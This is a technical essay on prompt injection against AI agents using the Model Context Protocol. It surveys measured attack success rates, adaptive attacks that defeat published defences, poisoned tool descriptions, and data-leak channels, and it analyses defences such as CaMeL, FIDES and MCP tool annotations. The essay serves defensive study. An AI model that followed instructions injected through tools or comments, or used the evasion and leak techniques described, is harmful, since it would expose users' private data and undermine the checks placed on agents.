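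According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report that accompanied the model in September 2026, a single attempt to inject instructions into the model succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0 per cent of the time overall, 4.1 per cent when the agent controlled a screen, and 0.0 per cent in tool use, the category closest to MCP. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.8 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 9.2 per cent against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. Against most of the others, they succeeded between 24 and 53 per cent of the time.

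Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's prompt injection detectors but left on the general misuse filters, which sent about a quarter of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model. This seems not to have affected the results, because the older model resisted injections about as well. Gray Swan apparently tested other companies' models through their public interfaces, which may include extra protection, so the difference in safeguards probably didn't favor Claude.

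OpenAI's figures can't be compared with Gray Swan's because they come from OpenAI's own automated attacker, GPT-Red. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in August 2026. In a direct attack, the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions. Indirect attacks, which reach the model through a tool, succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time, about 75 times as often. The indirect rate is the more relevant one for MCP users.

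These models are recent but no longer the newest. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 in November. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test, but it also reports that the model is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

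### Poisoned tool descriptions

Models did much worse in early tests of poisoned tool descriptions. MCPTox, a benchmark from August 2025, tested 20 models on more than 1,300 cases in which a poisoned description was meant to misdirect the agent's use of legitimate tools. It used 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. OpenAI's o1-mini did worst, with 72.8 per cent of attacks succeeding. The models rarely refused outright, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the highest refusal rate, refused in fewer than 3 per cent of cases. More capable models were often easier to mislead, because they were better at following instructions.

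Models have probably improved since then. Shaikh and Montaruli's overall rate in July 2026 was 23 per cent, but the difference from 72.8 per cent doesn't measure progress, because 23 per cent is an average for many models on different attacks and 72.8 per cent was the worst score of a single model.

Recent system cards report low attack success rates, but these are limited evidence of how well models resist instructions hidden in tool descriptions. Anthropic groups its tests by what the agent is doing (coding, using tools, controlling a screen or browsing) and describes the attack as an instruction hidden in content the agent processes during a task. A model could become very good at distrusting such content and still believe a tool's description, which it has to rely on to use the tool.

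### Why a fixed test flatters the defence

A fixed test replays known attacks, whereas a real attacker who fails changes the wording and tries again. Developers can train models against similar attacks, and a new model may resist the test's attacks simply because they were written for an older model.

A model's score can depend heavily on the collection of attacks used to test it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that 2.0 per cent of attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts in Gray Swan's test. A later edition of the test, with 670 more attacks and nine more scenarios, gave the 4.8 per cent quoted above. Anthropic had also changed some details of the set-up, but the new attacks are the most likely reason that the figure more than doubled.

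Anthropic also publishes results for an attacker that adapts. Gray Swan's tool Shade learned to attack 40 coding scenarios by testing attacks on earlier Claude models, then made 200 attempts at each scenario against newer ones. The table shows its results for models allowed to reason before answering, alongside those from the fixed test.

| Model | Fixed test: success within 15 attempts | Shade: successful attempts | Shade: scenarios broken within 200 attempts | Shade with injection detectors on |
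|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% of attempts, 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% of attempts, 20 of 40 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% of attempts, 11 of 40 scenarios |

The two tests give different answers about which model is safest. Fable 5.1 is well ahead on the fixed test, but Shade succeeded against it more than three times as often as against Opus 5. Fable 5.1 also scored six times better than Fable 5 on the fixed test, yet Shade succeeded against both at almost the same rate. Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, did best against Shade, which succeeded in 0.3 per cent of attempts and broke 7 scenarios. The fixed score would have been a poor basis for choosing a coding agent's model, at least against this attacker.

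Anthropic calls the Shade test deliberately permissive. A real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how the target has set up the agent, and repeated attempts may attract attention. That description is fair, but the test is lenient on the models in one respect, because Gray Swan ran the attacker unchanged, without training it on the new models.

Google found the same weakness in fixed tests while defending Gemini. Google DeepMind (2025) tried several published defences, such as paraphrasing untrusted text or screening it with a classifier, and found them promising against basic attacks. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) then adapted the attacks to the defences. According to SecurityWeek, this raised the attack success rate in 16 of 24 cases on Gemini 2.0. Google then trained later models on such attacks and reported that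 Gemini 2.5 resisted them much better.

The broadest evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Nasr and colleagues published in October 2025. They tuned attacks to each of 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). The reported attack success rates for most of these defences had originally been near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

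### What repeated attempts add up to

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all of *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts for the same chance. A mailbox or a public tracker can receive that many messages, and an attacker can often send them cheaply.

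But real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates for that model of 4.7 per cent for one attempt, 33.6 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for a hundred. The formula, which assumes independence, predicts 38 per cent for ten, which is close, and 99 per cent for a hundred, which is far too high. For Fable 5.1 with detectors on, the average success rate of 2.05 per cent per attempt implies that Shade would break 39 of its 40 scenarios, but it broke 18.

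The formula overstates the danger in these cases because the average hides large differences between scenarios. Suppose an attack works 20 per cent of the time in one scenario out of 20 and never in the other 19. The average success rate is 1 per cent, so for 100 attempts at each scenario the formula gives 63 per cent as the share of scenarios broken. The true share is 5 per cent, because the attacker will almost certainly break the one vulnerable scenario and none of the others. Applying the formula to the average gives too high an answer whenever success rates differ between scenarios and stay constant across attempts.

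Extrapolating from *p* underestimates the risk when the attacker learns, because each failure makes the next attempt more likely to succeed, or when *p* comes from weak attacks. On the coding part of Gray Swan's fixed test, attackers broke Fable 5.1 in 0.3 per cent of cases within 15 attempts. Assuming independent attempts, this implies a success rate of roughly 0.02 per cent per attempt and about 4 per cent after 200. Shade broke 78 per cent of its coding scenarios in 200 attempts. The comparison is rough because the scenarios were different, but the independence assumption alone could not plausibly explain a gap this large.

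Whether agents fail independently hardly matters to an attacker who doesn't care which victim he reaches. Anthropic gives the example of an e-mail sent to a thousand inboxes, each with an agent that summarises the mail. If the attack works on 0.1 per cent of such agents, it succeeds once on average, even if their failures are correlated. Correlation only affects how the failures cluster. If all the agents run the same model in the same host, the e-mail may work on nearly all of them or on none.

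### The case for relying on judgement

A model can handle situations that rule writers didn't foresee. If a stranger's bug report includes a step that uploads the programmer's SSH key, a good model can follow the other steps but not that one. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues more generally that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

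Relying on the model's judgement also preserves most of an agent's usefulness. Strict isolation between servers blocks legitimate combinations of tools along with hostile ones, whereas a model that recognises an injection can ignore it and finish the job. The main drawback is false alarms, and a score based only on attacks doesn't show how common they are.

Models have also improved quickly. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded within ten attempts in 33.6 per cent of cases against Opus 4.5 in late 2025 and in 0.7 per cent against Fable 5.1 in September 2026, though the two tests used different sets of attacks. Browser agents were especially weak. VentureBeat reports that in May 2026 attackers hijacked Anthropic's browser agent running Opus 4.8 in 31.5 per cent of attempts before safeguards were applied. The Decoder reports that with Opus 5 and Anthropic's own protections, the rate was zero across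 129 scenarios.

Zero failures in 129 scenarios is an impressive result, but it is still an estimate. If the true failure rate were 2.3 per cent, a random sample of that size would contain no failures about one time in 20. According to the September system card, its browser attacks came from tests on the older Opus 4.7 and still work on newer models when the extra safeguards are off, so the result is partly due to the safeguards. Most of these safeguards are trained detectors. One kind checks tool results before the model acts on them, and another checks the calls the model proposes. Having to get past both makes an attack harder, but each has its own error rate.

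### What no success rate can promise

A measured attack success rate is an average over the inputs that testers tried, whereas an attacker looks for one input that works. He can often search in private by buying access to the same model and practising until an attack succeeds reliably. The target may then see only one attempt, and the rate that matters is how often his best attack succeeds against her particular set-up, which nobody has measured. His practice will be less useful if he doesn't know which tools and standing instructions her agent has. That is a real obstacle, but it comes from his lack of information rather than from the model's resistance.

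The test conditions may also differ from ordinary use in ways the model can detect. OpenAI warns in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and advises readers to weigh the results together with its findings on models that notice they are being tested. This warning is about alignment tests in general, but it applies equally to prompt injection tests.

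More training can lower the success rate of injected instructions, perhaps greatly. It can't guarantee that a large language model will refuse all of them, because nobody can test every text a stranger might write, and nobody yet knows how to prove that a model will always refuse. The Decoder notes that OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. By contrast, repeated attempts gain an attacker nothing against a database that keeps values separate from commands.

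How much this matters depends on how much harm a failure would do. If a hostile comment occasionally spoils the programmer's summary of this week's issues, she can read the issues herself, so a failure rate of one in a thousand is acceptable. The same rate may be too high if a failure means that her assistant sends her design notes to a stranger, because she can't take them back.

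## Rules enforced outside the model

Some security designs assume that an attacker will eventually write text the model obeys, so they limit what the model can do when that happens. Sandboxes and limits on outgoing connections restrict whole programs. Newer designs restrict individual tool calls. Some keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the calls, and others record where each piece of data came from and check that record before a call goes out.

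### One model plans, another reads

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, April 2023) proposes an assistant with two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives text from outside sources. The quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software sits between them and stores the quarantined model's answers in named variables. The privileged model can have the software display a variable or pass it to a tool, but receives only the variable's name.

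Suppose the programmer wants a summary of this week's issues mailed to her colleague Ana. The privileged model decides to fetch the issues, have the quarantined model summarise them and mail the result to Ana. A hostile comment reaches only the quarantined model, so it can spoil the summary but can't start a search of her notes or change the recipient.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that this design protects the choice of tool calls but not the data that goes into them. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so anyone who can write in the notes can make it return a different one. The assistant then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

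### CaMeL, step by step

Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a repair in March 2025, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. They named their system CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to extend the system, both describe how it handles a request:

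1. The privileged model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of the Python language.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from outside text, the interpreter passes that text to the quarantined model, which has to answer in a set format, such as an e-mail address.
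4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tags on the call's arguments. If the policy doesn't allow the call, the system can refuse it or ask the user.

In Bob's case, the address carries a tag showing that it came from the meeting notes. If the policy for sending mail requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter stops and asks the user. How convincing the planted text was doesn't matter, because no model takes part in the check.

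The design also helps with privacy. The company that runs the privileged model sees the request but not the tool results, and the quarantined model can be a small one running on the user's own machine.

### FIDES and the rule for combining labels

Two months later, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presented FIDES, a Microsoft system. FIDES keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses one call at a time and can react to earlier results. Untrusted text can therefore enter the model's context, so FIDES labels the context as well as the data.

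An information-flow label has two parts. The first is T for trusted or U for untrusted, and the second is the set of people who may read the data. If a value *z* derives from *x* and *y*, then:

trust(*z*) = T if trust(*x*) = T and trust(*y*) = T; otherwise U

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

A derived value is no more trusted than its least trusted source, and only people who may read every source may read it. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text based on both. Computer scientists call this way of combining labels a join and write it label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*), where *z* is derived from *x* and *y*.

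The rule also covers the model's output, which gets the combined label of everything in the context because the host can't determine which parts influenced it. This is deliberately pessimistic. Once a stranger's comment is in the context, even a tool call that the programmer's own words prompted counts as untrusted.

FIDES compares the labels with two kinds of policy before a call:

- **Trusted action.** A call with consequences may proceed only if the decision to make it is trusted, along with the arguments that matter.
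- **Permitted flow.** A call that sends data *d* to a set of recipients *R* may proceed only if *R* ⊆ readers(*d*), meaning that every recipient is allowed to read the data.

With these rules alone, reading one untrusted issue would block most later calls. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results in variables, as the two-model design does, and leaves trusted fields visible. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool, have a quarantined model answer a question about it, or open it, which makes the context untrusted. The planning model can also require the quarantined model to answer only yes or no. A policy may let the planning model see such an answer without marking the context untrusted, because one bit can hardly carry an instruction.

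### The programmer's e-mail, with labels

Suppose only the programmer and Ana may read the design notes. The programmer asks which of this week's issues are already answered in the notes. In a comment, a stranger asks the assistant to mail the notes to the stranger's address. The table shows the labels in a host that checks calls but doesn't hide anything.

| Step | New item | Label of the item | Label of the context afterwards |
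|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The programmer's request | T, anyone | T, anyone |
| 2 | The stranger's comment | U, anyone | U, anyone |
| 3 | The design notes | T, {programmer, Ana} | U, {programmer, Ana} |
| 4 | A proposed e-mail to the stranger | U, {programmer, Ana} | The check fails |

The host lets the assistant fetch the notes in step 3, because reading a local file has no outside effect. The e-mail then fails both tests, because the decision to send it came from an untrusted context and the stranger isn't among the permitted readers. The host refuses the call or asks the programmer, whatever the comment said.

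If the comment instead asked the assistant to mail the notes to Ana, the flow would be permitted but the action would still be untrusted. The policy in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lets a tool send data out if either the flow is permitted or the action is trusted, so it would allow the mail. No secret would leak, but a stranger would have caused Ana to receive a message from the programmer. A host that required both conditions would block this message, but also many that the programmer wanted to send.

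Hiding the issues from the planner avoids some of these refusals. Suppose the programmer asks for the comparison to be mailed to Ana. The issues stay in a variable, a quarantined model compares them with the notes, and its answer goes into a second variable labelled U, {programmer, Ana}. The planner has read nothing untrusted, so its decision to mail Ana is still trusted, and the label allows Ana to read the contents. If the policy accepts an untrusted message body, the mail is sent without a prompt. The comment may have distorted the comparison, but it could not add a tool call or change the recipient.

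### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the benchmark most of this research uses, simulates an office suite, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. Testers pair its 97 ordinary user tasks with attacks planted in the data the agent reads. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o. The table gives the number of successful attacks and the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

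| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, checks off | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, checks on | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, the ordinary agent completed 84 per cent of tasks, compared with 50 per cent for FIDES with its checks on. The ordinary agent with label checks added completed 42 per cent, so hiding data in variables recovered eight percentage points. Some tasks failed because the policy worked as intended, for example when a task told the agent to follow the instructions in a file. Others failed because GPT-4o mixed up variable names. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 16 percentage points more of the tasks than the ordinary agent with checks.

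The zeros exclude attacks that Costa and colleagues thought AgentDojo had misjudged. Under the benchmark's own scoring, three attacks succeeded against FIDES with checks on. Costa and colleagues also marked a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a real host doesn't know in advance where an attacker will write.

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Later tests by other researchers support this claim much better for blocking attacks than for completing tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's published code to their set-up, which may have reduced the number of tasks it completed.

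Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, used an attacker that rewrote its planted text after seeing how often each version worked. They tested CaMeL and three other systems that limit an agent's actions, on five models and three of AgentDojo's four settings. CaMeL protected best overall, but on four of the models it also lost the most completed tasks. Their results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash show the trade-off:

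| Defence | Successful attacks, of 389 | Tasks completed, of 57 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 51 |
| CaMeL | 2 | 22 |
| ROPE | 6 | 42 |
| DRIFT | 11 | 34 |
| Progent | 18 | 45 |

ROPE traces only the origin of sensitive arguments, such as the payee of a transfer, and blocks a call if one came from outside text. This narrower check stopped nearly as many attacks as CaMeL while allowing almost twice as many tasks. Progent and DRIFT use a language model to derive the permitted actions from the user's request and to revise or check them during the run, so their protection still depends partly on a model's judgement.

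CaMeL helps less on such a test when the model already resists injections. Compared with no defence, it reduced successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 from 7 to 2, but also reduced completed tasks from 40 to 23. The guarantee may still be worth the lost tasks, since a determined attacker would try far more than six rounds of rewriting.

On this benchmark, most of CaMeL's security benefit seems to come from separating the planner from the reader, and much of its loss in completed tasks from the label checks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policies switched off and on, using GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5. With the policies off, 5 of 622 attacked runs succeeded, and the two models completed 32 and 34 of 48 task runs. With the policies on, none of 588 attacked runs succeeded, but each model completed only 18 task runs. The 48 runs cover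 16 tasks, so the true loss could be considerably smaller or larger.

Garby and colleagues explain that separation works so well here because in 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attacker needs a call that a plan for the user's task would never contain. But separation alone does not guarantee security. When the user asked CaMeL to follow the instructions in a file, its planner sometimes wrote a program that read the file and ran whichever tool the file named. With the policies off, attacks could succeed this way.

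Other researchers have tried the designs in new settings. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to groups of cooperating agents and reports that they generally complete only a few fewer tasks than when each agent is protected separately. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a screen. CaMeL added 1.88 times the unprotected agent's token use (tokens are the units of text that models process and vendors charge for), and FIDES added 29.6 times because its planner reread the whole history at every step. Attackers who disguised what was on the screen could still mislead both the agent and the extra checks meant to catch them.

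### Fewer prompts for the same work

The comparisons so far may put label checks at an unfair disadvantage. Kolluri and colleagues point out that many real agents ask a person before every call that has consequences. Benchmarks usually let an unprotected agent make those calls freely, as if a person had approved each one, but count a defended agent's task as failed when a policy blocks a call.

They therefore counted how many approvals each agent needed to finish its AgentDojo tasks with the model o3-mini. An ordinary agent that asked before every consequential call needed 48.2 on average over five runs. With labels, the same agent asked only when a check failed and needed 32.4. FIDES needed 18.8. It also finished 50.1 per cent of tasks without any approval, compared with 24.3 per cent for the ordinary agent.

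Their own agent, Prudentia, reached 59.1 per cent. It uses the same checks as FIDES, but its planner takes the policies into account and can avoid opening a variable when that would block a later call. It can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of text as trusted. If an e-mail lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the e-mail once instead of approving ten calls.

An endorsement gives the text much more power than a single approval would. If the programmer endorses a long bug report and misses one hostile line, the model may follow that line, and the trusted-action check will no longer stop the resulting action. Yan's experiment on approval gives little reason to expect that she will spend more time reading each prompt, even if there are fewer of them. Kolluri and colleagues assume that users review requests properly, and they suggest showing the labels and the origin of the data in the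 prompt, since an attacker can't alter either.

### Tasks that have to follow what they find

How well separation works depends heavily on the task. It works best when the planner can choose every tool call without seeing the data. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether this is possible, and found it impossible for 44 per cent of the banking tasks and 43 per cent of the Slack tasks, but for only 5 per cent of the office tasks.

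If the programmer asks the assistant to follow the steps in a bug report, she wants a stranger's text to determine the tool calls. The planner can have the quarantined model choose from a short list of actions, such as "run the tests" or "open the settings page". An attacker can then cause a wrong choice but can't add an action to the list. Any other action needs her endorsement or an approval.

Vague requests cause the same difficulty. Ma and colleagues separated tasks that state the action from tasks that leave it to outside text, such as "do everything on my to-do list". Attacks on an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 26 per cent of fully specified tasks and 62.5 per cent of those that left the action open. ROPE, Progent and DRIFT kept the rate at or below 11 per cent for every kind of task on the paper's three main models. But Progent and DRIFT often did so by allowing only read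 operations, which would prevent an agent from completing much of a to-do list.

Newer benchmarks contain more tasks of this kind. On AgentDyn, which covers coding, shopping and daily errands, Ma and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7 per cent of tasks without a defence, 43.3 per cent with ROPE and 6.7 per cent with Progent. They didn't test CaMeL because that would have required writing extensive policies for each setting. They report that the original AgentDyn evaluation of CaMeL found no successful attacks and no completed tasks.

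### False content in a permitted answer

A label records where a sentence came from and who may read it, not whether it is true. Costa and colleagues describe an e-mail containing an instruction for the quarantined model to write an empty summary. The planner then sends the empty summary to the right person, and every check passes.

The damage can be greater when an agent makes payments. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori, whose planner writes a program before it has read anything. In that program, the planner may endorse certain outside data as trusted. With its checks on, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs using GPT-5.2. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. When the planner could not endorse data, the agent resisted this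 attack but completed fewer tasks.

A policy that accepts any reply the user requested has a similar weakness. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes how a hostile e-mail could make a quarantined model add private information to a reply. The policy would let that reply through. If the policy also checks who may read the information, it stops every public reply based on the programmer's notes, so she still has to approve each one.

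### Leaks that the labels miss

FIDES tracks secrets that the agent copies or summarises, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's behaviour. If the agent calls one website when secret notes mention a feature and another when they don't, the websites' operators learn something about the notes. Timing and message length can also reveal information. Costa and colleagues accept these leaks because a stricter rule would block nearly every outside call after the agent had read anything secret.

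CaMeL tries to track the program's choices, but Garby and colleagues found gaps. It could miss a leak when a secret determined which lines of the program ran. Untracked software also restarted failed programs, so an attacker could repeat a small leak until it revealed a whole secret. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a related computer-checked proof that tags that track data but not the program's choices can't protect every plan.

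These gaps can be closed. Randori runs in a small programming language for which Garby and colleagues also have a computer-checked proof that labels follow every value and every choice. The agent first tests its program on made-up data, so a failed attempt there can't reveal real data. The proof does not rule out leaks through whether a program finishes, and it assumes that people have labelled the sources correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool.

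### Who writes the labels and policies

Someone has to decide which data is trusted and what each tool may do with it. Debenedetti and colleagues list the work of writing and maintaining these policies as a weakness of CaMeL, and Willison doubts that ordinary users could manage it. Data labels are also hard to get right. Costa and colleagues take an e-mail's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, although the recipients may have shared it more widely. Servers that record who wrote what, such as the issue tracker, would help if they sent labels with their results.

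Tool definitions are also a problem for users of the Model Context Protocol. Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy. So do Kolluri and colleagues, who explicitly exclude tool poisoning. But the planner reads every description, including the one from the time-zone company. If the host labeled that description untrusted, the combining rule would make every decision untrusted from the start. A host that uses these designs therefore needs another way to secure its definitions, such as pinning them after a careful review or replacing the tool author's wording.

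*A2M* (2026) describes an attack on MCP agents and tests it against a defence modelled on FIDES, with third-party results labelled untrusted and sensitive local files labelled confidential. With GLM-4.6 as the model, attacks still succeeded between 11.1 and 22.9 per cent of the time across three goals. The test used a simplified version of FIDES, so it doesn't contradict Costa and colleagues' results. The successful attacks presumably used calls that the policy allowed or data that the labels didn't cover. *SoK* (2026), a survey of defences, adds that flows that are each permitted can still do harm in combination.

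### Simpler patterns

An agent built for a narrow purpose may not need labels. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can be made reliably safe with current language models, and recommend restricting what each agent can do. They argue that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action, and they describe six design patterns based on this principle.

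| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed menu of actions | The model picks from prepared actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses all its calls before reading any data | Change the contents of a call, such as the body of an e-mail |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
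| Dual LLM | The planner handles outside text only through variables | Falsify a variable |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Falsify the values the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The host removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Affect the first step, if the user pasted it into the prompt |

The fixed menu gives the strongest protection but is the least useful. A shop's chatbot can work this way if customers only need a link to their last order or to the page for changing a password. But a file-search assistant's developers would have to prepare every command in advance, and its users would lose most of the benefit of a language model.

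Context minimisation covers a case that CaMeL and FIDES leave out. Both treat the user's request as trusted, but a user may paste text from a web page without noticing an instruction in it. If the host turns the request into a database query and then deletes the original wording, the pasted instruction can't affect how the model presents the results.

Map-reduce fits the programmer's first question. A separate model could compare each issue with her notes and answer only yes or no, and ordinary software could list the issues marked yes. A hostile comment could put its own issue on the list or keep it off, but could not affect the others or send anything out. A developer would have to build this agent in advance, whereas CaMeL's planner can write a similar program when she asks. The label checks then guard against plans that no developer has reviewed.

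## Risk and provenance labels in the protocol

CaMeL and FIDES depend on correct labels for data and tools. The programmer's host has to work with servers its developers have never seen, so the labels must come from the protocol, the user or a third party.

### Four hints about each tool

MCP has had tool annotations since its March 2025 revision, and they are still optional in the 2026-07-28 revision. One is a display title, and the other four are yes-or-no labels, each with a cautious default.

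| Annotation | Question | Answer assumed if the server gives none |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Can it delete or overwrite things, as well as add them? | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Can the host safely repeat a call with the same arguments? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Does the tool deal with outside systems or people? | Yes |

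None of the four labels covers private data. The programmer's file store could truthfully mark its search tool as read-only and closed to the outside, the mildest combination available, and the tool would still return her design notes. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026) makes the same point about a tool that reads credentials from local files. Dumbris observes in *MCP Tool Annotations* that the last label also merges two different risks, taking in text from strangers and sending data out. A host therefore can't use these labels alone to check for Willison's three conditions for data theft.

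### What use is a label that may be false?

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) described the original debate in a March 2026 post. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's two creators, thought the information would be very useful if it were reliable, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer, who wrote the proposal, argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title.

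As a compromise, the specification defines all annotations as hints, which clients MUST treat as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Each client decides how much weight to give them. The .NET development kit's documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, adds that clients "should never make tool use decisions" based on annotations from untrusted servers.

The rule about untrusted servers is weak because nobody has defined a trusted server. According to the maintainers, most clients treat a server as trusted once it is installed. By that standard, the time-zone company's server became trusted when the programmer added it to her settings, and the rule excludes almost no servers.

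Spahr-Summers' question has a partial answer, because some false labels are more harmful than others. If an unknown server marks a tool as destructive, the host can show a prompt, and the worst result is an unnecessary prompt. If the same server marks a tool as read-only and the host skips the prompt, a false label removes a protection. A host can therefore add protections based on any server's labels, but should remove them only based on labels from servers it has reason to trust. This differs slightly from Hosmer's view, since it uses some labels from untrusted servers.

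### What hosts do with the hints

Dumbris describes how several products use the read-only label. VS Code's Copilot asks for confirmation before running any tool not marked read-only. ChatGPT's developer mode labels each tool "READ" or "WRITE", and uses "WRITE" if the server gave no annotation. Claude Code runs tools marked read-only in parallel, for speed, and runs the others one at a time. GitHub's server has a read-only mode that offers only the tools GitHub has marked read-only, and about 17 per cent of the server's users turn it on.

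These products may not be typical. Yao and colleagues found only one host that used annotations by default to decide whether to ask the user. In March 2026, the maintainers knew of no client that let users filter tools by annotation or showed annotations in its approval prompts. They also found that many servers ship without annotations and that clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults.

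Dumbris blames a vicious circle in which server developers don't add labels because most clients ignore them, and client developers don't build features for labels because most servers lack them. The maintainers add that users want different things. Developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxes, while companies want more labels than MCP has.

### Hints and contracts

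Suppose a calendar server marks its tool for deleting events as read-only, by mistake or on purpose. Under the rule Dumbris describes for VS Code, the editor would run the tool without asking the programmer, so a stranger's comment could lead the model to delete her appointments. The cautious defaults wouldn't help, because they apply only when a label is missing.

If her access token permits only reading, the calendar service refuses the deletion regardless of the label. The maintainers call this kind of guarantee a contract because it enforces a decision, while a hint only informs one. They argue that if a proposed annotation is useful only when it is true, it belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the software that runs the tool.

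| Decision by the host | Result if the label is false | Is a hint enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Sort tools or colour them by risk | A misleading display | Yes |
| Add a prompt for a tool marked destructive | An unnecessary prompt | Yes, from any server |
| Skip the prompt for a tool marked read-only | An unwanted change with no warning | Only from a trusted server; a read-only token is safer |
| Repeat a failed call marked safe to repeat | A second payment or e-mail | Only from a trusted server |
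| Rely on a tool not to send data out | A leak | No; this needs a sandbox or network limits |

If a host skips confirmation prompts for read-only tools, it can leak private data even when the read-only label is accurate. Fetching a web page changes nothing, but the requested address can contain a sentence from the programmer's notes, which is then sent to the site. The host should therefore also check whether a tool contacts outside systems before skipping the prompt.

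A proposal called SEP-1862 would make the hints more precise. Some tools can either read or delete, depending on an argument, and must currently carry the label for their most dangerous use. In *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, gyorgy explains that under SEP-1862 the client would send the server the arguments of a planned call and receive labels for that call alone. This would reduce needless prompts, but the server would receive the arguments before the user had approved anything. A malicious server could therefore collect private data even from a call the user refused, a risk gyorgy doesn't mention.

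### SEP-1913: labels on results

A server declares a tool's annotations before it returns any comments, so the annotations can't show which comments are the programmer's and which are a stranger's. SEP-1913, "Trust and Sensitivity Annotations", would add labels to the results. Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI wrote the proposal, and the maintainers say it grew out of gaps the two companies found when running MCP in production.

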